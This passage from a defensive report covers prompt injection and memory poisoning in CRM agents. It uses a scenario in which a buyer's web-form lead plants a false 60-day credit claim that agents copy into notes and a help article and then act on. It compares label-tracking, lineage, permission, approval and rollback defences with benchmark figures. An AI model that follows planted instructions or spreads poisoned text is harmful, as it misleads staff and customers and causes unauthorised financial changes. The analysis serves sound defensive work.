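| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even with the basic agent. Hiding untrusted text made the protected agent more useful, by about 8 percentage points on average with GPT-4o and 16 with OpenAI's o1. But with GPT-4o, FIDES with checks still completed only 50% of tasks, averaged over the four settings, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent.

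The zeros count forbidden actions and leave out false statements. The researchers reviewed the reported attacks by hand and excluded those that changed a text's wording but not the agent's actions. FIDES also treats replies to the user as harmless, so it would let a briefing repeat the credit claim to the sales representative.

Some tasks failed because the policy worked as intended. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. CRM agents constantly follow instructions in text they read when they handle customers' requests.

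Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, consider the usual comparison unfair. An unprotected agent in real use normally asks a person to approve each consequential action, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when an action breaks the policy. They therefore counted approvals as well as completed tasks. Their own system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the planning model what the policies are, so that it can look for a plan that complies with them. These are the AgentDojo results for OpenAI's o3-mini:

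| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic, with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | 16 to 17 |

(The last figure is calculated from the published ratio.)

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, Prudentia blocked all attacks and needed no approvals. The tasks were to upvote a post or comment on it, and the agent could do both without reading any untrusted text. A CRM agent will rarely be able to avoid reading untrusted text, because what to do with a lead nearly always depends on what the buyer wrote.

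### The credit claim in a field without a label

Each AgentDojo task finishes within one session, so these results do not show what happens to a label after the agent writes to a record. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, every item in the store has a label, and text that a tool writes gets the combined label of everything that influenced it. In their tests, software added the labels as tools read the data. An ordinary CRM text field has no place to store a label.

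*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes how a tool call can change a database row without leaving a record that links the new value to the prompt behind it.

The table follows the buyer's claim through the supplier's CRM in both cases.

| Step | Fields without labels | Fields with labels |
|---|---|---|
| The website creates the lead | The CRM stores the text | The CRM stores the text and U |
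| The agent reads the lead | The software knows that leads come from a public form, so the context is U | The context is U |
| The agent writes the account note | The CRM stores only the text, and U disappears when the session ends | The CRM stores the text, U, and a link to the lead |
| A support agent opens the account weeks later | Only staff and agents write account notes, so the software treats the note as T | The software reads U |
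| The support agent tries to cancel the late-payment fee | The policy allows it | The policy blocks it or asks a person |

Without stored labels, the supplier could forbid all writes after an agent has read outside text, but then the agent could not log an enquiry. If the supplier instead treated every account note as untrusted, its agents could not act on notes that its own staff had written.

Stored labels avoid both problems, but a label that covers too much text will eventually become U, because combining labels can turn T into U and never the reverse. For example, if an account's single notes field has twenty entries by staff and one based on the buyer's form, one label for the field makes all twenty-one untrusted. To avoid this, the supplier would need to label each entry separately.

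Two labels are also too few for credit decisions. A note based only on the sales representative's words would be labeled T because the representative is a trusted employee, even though the representative has no authority over credit. Costa and colleagues mention a more detailed label, the set of people who may have contributed to a text. Combining two texts combines their sets. The account note would have the label {buyer, representative}, so a policy that accepts payment terms only from {finance} would reject it.

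### Storing each memory's ancestors

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) presents a memory that keeps labels from one session to the next. Each entry has a digital signature, a trust label and a list of its parents, the entries that were in the context when the agent wrote it. In one test, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document in a first session and saved the summary. In a second session, it retrieved only the summary and tried to send an email.

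| Defence | Label on the summary in the second session | Document recorded as parent | Email sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trusted | No | Yes |
| Signatures only | Trusted | No | Yes |
| MemLineage | External | Yes | No |

The test used scripted behaviour instead of a live model, so it shows that the mechanism works as designed but not how often it would help. In a small trial with live models, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the unwanted action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few runs, the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

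An agent often has text in its context that has no effect on what it writes. MemLineage can therefore give each parent a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for its influence on the new entry, and ignore parents below a threshold τ. With labels numbered from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), the label of a new entry is

label = the highest label among parents with *w* > τ

If no parent exceeds the threshold, the entry counts as trusted, so a long chain of rewritings can remove the untrusted label. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the weight starts at 0.9 and each further rewriting multiplies it by 0.7, which gives 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With the threshold τ at 0.3, the label survives four rewritings and disappears at the fifth. The supplier's chain from lead to help article has only three rewritings, but a feedback loop could easily add two more. Giving every parent a weight of 1 prevents the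 loss but marks more harmless entries as untrusted.

MemLineage also has rules about who may supply each detail of an action. For example, a payment's recipient may come from a trusted bill but not from a note with an outside origin. If the agent proposes a value from the wrong source, the software can substitute an authorised value if it has one. Ouyang and Hou tried this on six combinations of a banking task and an attack from AgentDojo. The agent completed five of the six tasks with substitution and four when the software refused instead, and no attack succeeded either way. Without MemLineage, the agent completed two tasks, and one attack succeeded.

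For the supplier, such a rule could accept payment terms only from the finance department's list, so the software would replace the support agent's 60 days with the standard 30.

### Separate agents for reading and writing

A company whose CRM cannot store labels can still limit what any one agent is able to do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties of an agent:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
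- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change data or communicate with the outside.

Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of these three abilities in any one session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

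The supplier could follow this rule with two agents. An intake agent reads leads and writes notes but cannot see sensitive customer data, so it has A and C. An accounts agent sees customer data and changes payment terms but reads only internal records, so it has B and C. The buyer's claim still reaches the accounts agent, because the intake agent puts it in a note that the accounts agent reads as an internal record. Meta counts the properties per session and treats a fresh context as a new start, but both agents' sessions use the same CRM.

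Meta suggests that an agent of the second kind should filter its data by "author-lineage", meaning who wrote it. The intake agent wrote the note in the supplier's CRM, so the filter would help only if the CRM also recorded that the agent had based the note on a web form.

The supplier can limit what the intake agent passes to the other agent. If the intake agent can fill in only a product from a list, a quantity and a preferred date, no field can hold an instruction or a remark about credit. The quantity could still be false, but that does little harm because the buyer decides how much to order. The supplier would lose useful remarks, such as that a customer's loading dock closes at noon, unless an employee reads the original form.

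### Permissions by field and append-only notes

Permissions can also apply to individual fields. If only finance can change payment terms and cancel fees, an agent misled by the credit claim cannot act on it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives a similar example. An agent that pays invoices notices that a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The payment system may accept both the vendor and the amount, but nobody asked the agent to make new commitments.

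Free-text fields make this measure less effective, because the agent can put the claim in a note it is allowed to write, where an employee who has the permission the agent lacks can read it.

Append-only notes let an agent add entries but not change or delete existing ones. A false note cannot overwrite an email in which finance refused a credit, and investigators can see what the record said on any earlier date. But the false note also stays in the record. If an employee corrects it by adding another note, the next agent may read both, so retrieval has to leave out withdrawn notes.

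OpenAI's guide refers readers to the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* from OWASP, which publishes lists of common software risks. The guide's own entry on context and memory poisoning advises companies to isolate and review persistent context and to make sure that it "cannot silently redirect sensitive actions". Field permissions help prevent such redirection, but review is harder to do well.

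### What a reviewer can judge

Many of the defences above end by asking a person to confirm an action, and Salesforce added confirmation steps after PipeLeak and SalesBleed. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. Meta also says that a design that follows its rule can fail if users confirm warnings blindly.

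Suppose the supplier's agent writes 200 notes a day and one in a thousand contains a planted claim. At 30 seconds per note, review takes an hour and 40 minutes a day, and the reviewer sees a planted claim about once a week. A reviewer who approved every note without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time, and so would have little reason to read them.

A careful reviewer may do no better with the credit note, because the request doesn't show that the note came from the web form. The reviewer would have to check every note about credit with finance, including the honest ones. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that approval requests should show where data came from and whether it is trusted, but they leave the design to future work. Their experiments assume that people approve the right actions and stop the harmful ones, so the results do not measure how well people review.

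The choice of what to approve also matters. In Prudentia, a user can endorse text, which changes its label from U to T. One endorsement of an email that lists ten jobs replaces ten separate approvals, but it covers the whole text. A representative who endorses the buyer's lead so that the agent can book a product demonstration also endorses the sentence about credit. If the CRM stores the new label, that sentence stays trusted in every later session.

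The supplier would do better to ask for approval before an agent cancels a fee than before it writes a note. There are far fewer cancellations to review, and the reviewer can see what depends on the claim. Approval does not work for every kind of harm, however. OpenAI points out that approving an outgoing message does not undo the agent's earlier reading of sensitive data, so a company has to limit that access as well.

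### Finding everything that came from the lead

If the supplier discovers the false claim and deletes the lead, the claim remains in the call summary, the account note, the case resolution and the help article, as well as in notes on any other accounts that agents updated from the article. A search for the original wording would miss rephrased copies and would also return records of customers who really have 60-day credit.

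Repair therefore needs a record of what each text was derived from, such as MemLineage's lists of parents. With that record, the supplier could proceed as follows.

1. Stop agents from retrieving the lead and from writing to any record that descends from it.
2. Follow the links from the lead to every text made from it, then to every text made from those.
3. Check each of these texts, and correct it or restore an earlier version.
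4. Let the agents write again, and check that none of them can still retrieve a withdrawn copy.

MemLineage supports the first two steps by preserving its history. To delete an entry, it logs a marker containing the entry's identifier and the reason for deletion. It keeps the original log item, so investigators can still prove that the entry existed.

The history can also be too broad to be useful. Suppose the agent reads 40 overnight leads in one session and then writes a note on each. If every lead counts as a parent of every note, the log contains 1,600 links, of which perhaps 40 reflect real influence, and one bad lead makes all 40 notes suspect. If the agent handles each lead in its own session, the log contains 40 links, and one bad lead makes only one note suspect.

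Software can record only what software reads, so no log connects the agent's briefing to what the representative then told the buyer on the phone. An investigator would have to ask the representative.

### Restoring records without losing good changes

Versioned records keep every earlier state, so the supplier can return to a rollback point, a moment before the poisoned text had any effect. The account might have the following history.

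| Version | Change | Based on the lead's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finance sets 30-day terms | No |
| 2 | The agent adds the note about 60-day credit | Yes |
| 3 | An employee corrects the delivery address | No |
| 4 | A support agent cancels the late-payment fee | Yes |

Returning to version 1 removes the false note and restores the fee, but it also brings back the wrong address, so the supplier then needs to reapply the address change. An employee can do this by hand for one account, but rolling back the whole CRM by six weeks would discard every sale, complaint and correction entered since.

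MemSecBench measured the same trade-off in agents' memories. Chen and colleagues asked agents to clean up their memory, without telling them which content was malicious, and compared the memory before and after.

| Result | Share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| The agent removed or neutralised the malicious content | 86.3% |
| It kept all the harmless memories it was supposed to keep | 62.5% |
| It did both | 56.1% |

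In about 30% of cases, the agent removed the malicious content but damaged something else. Results ranged from 21.2% to 93.3% across the 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. The best and worst results both came from the A-MEM memory system, the best with OpenClaw and GPT-5.5 and the worst with Hermes and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A memory system that was much easier to repair was not always much more resistant to attack. When OpenClaw ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replacing its own memory with A-MEM lowered the attack completion rate only from 59.0% to 56.5%, but raised the repair success rate from 46.3% to 87.6%.

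The supplier's clean-up would probably be harder than the repairs in these tests. Chen and colleagues started each repair from a copy of the memory made just after the malicious content entered it, before the agent had used that memory in another task. By the time the supplier notices the false credit terms, agents may have copied them into several kinds of record. The benchmark also relied on the agent to make the repair. A company that keeps old versions of its records and tracks which records were derived from which could do much of the repair with ordinary software, without guessing which memories to keep.

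Some effects lie outside the CRM. If new business customers have read in the help article that they have 60 days to pay, restoring the old version does not withdraw that promise. The supplier has to find out who they are, write to them, and decide whether to honour the terms.
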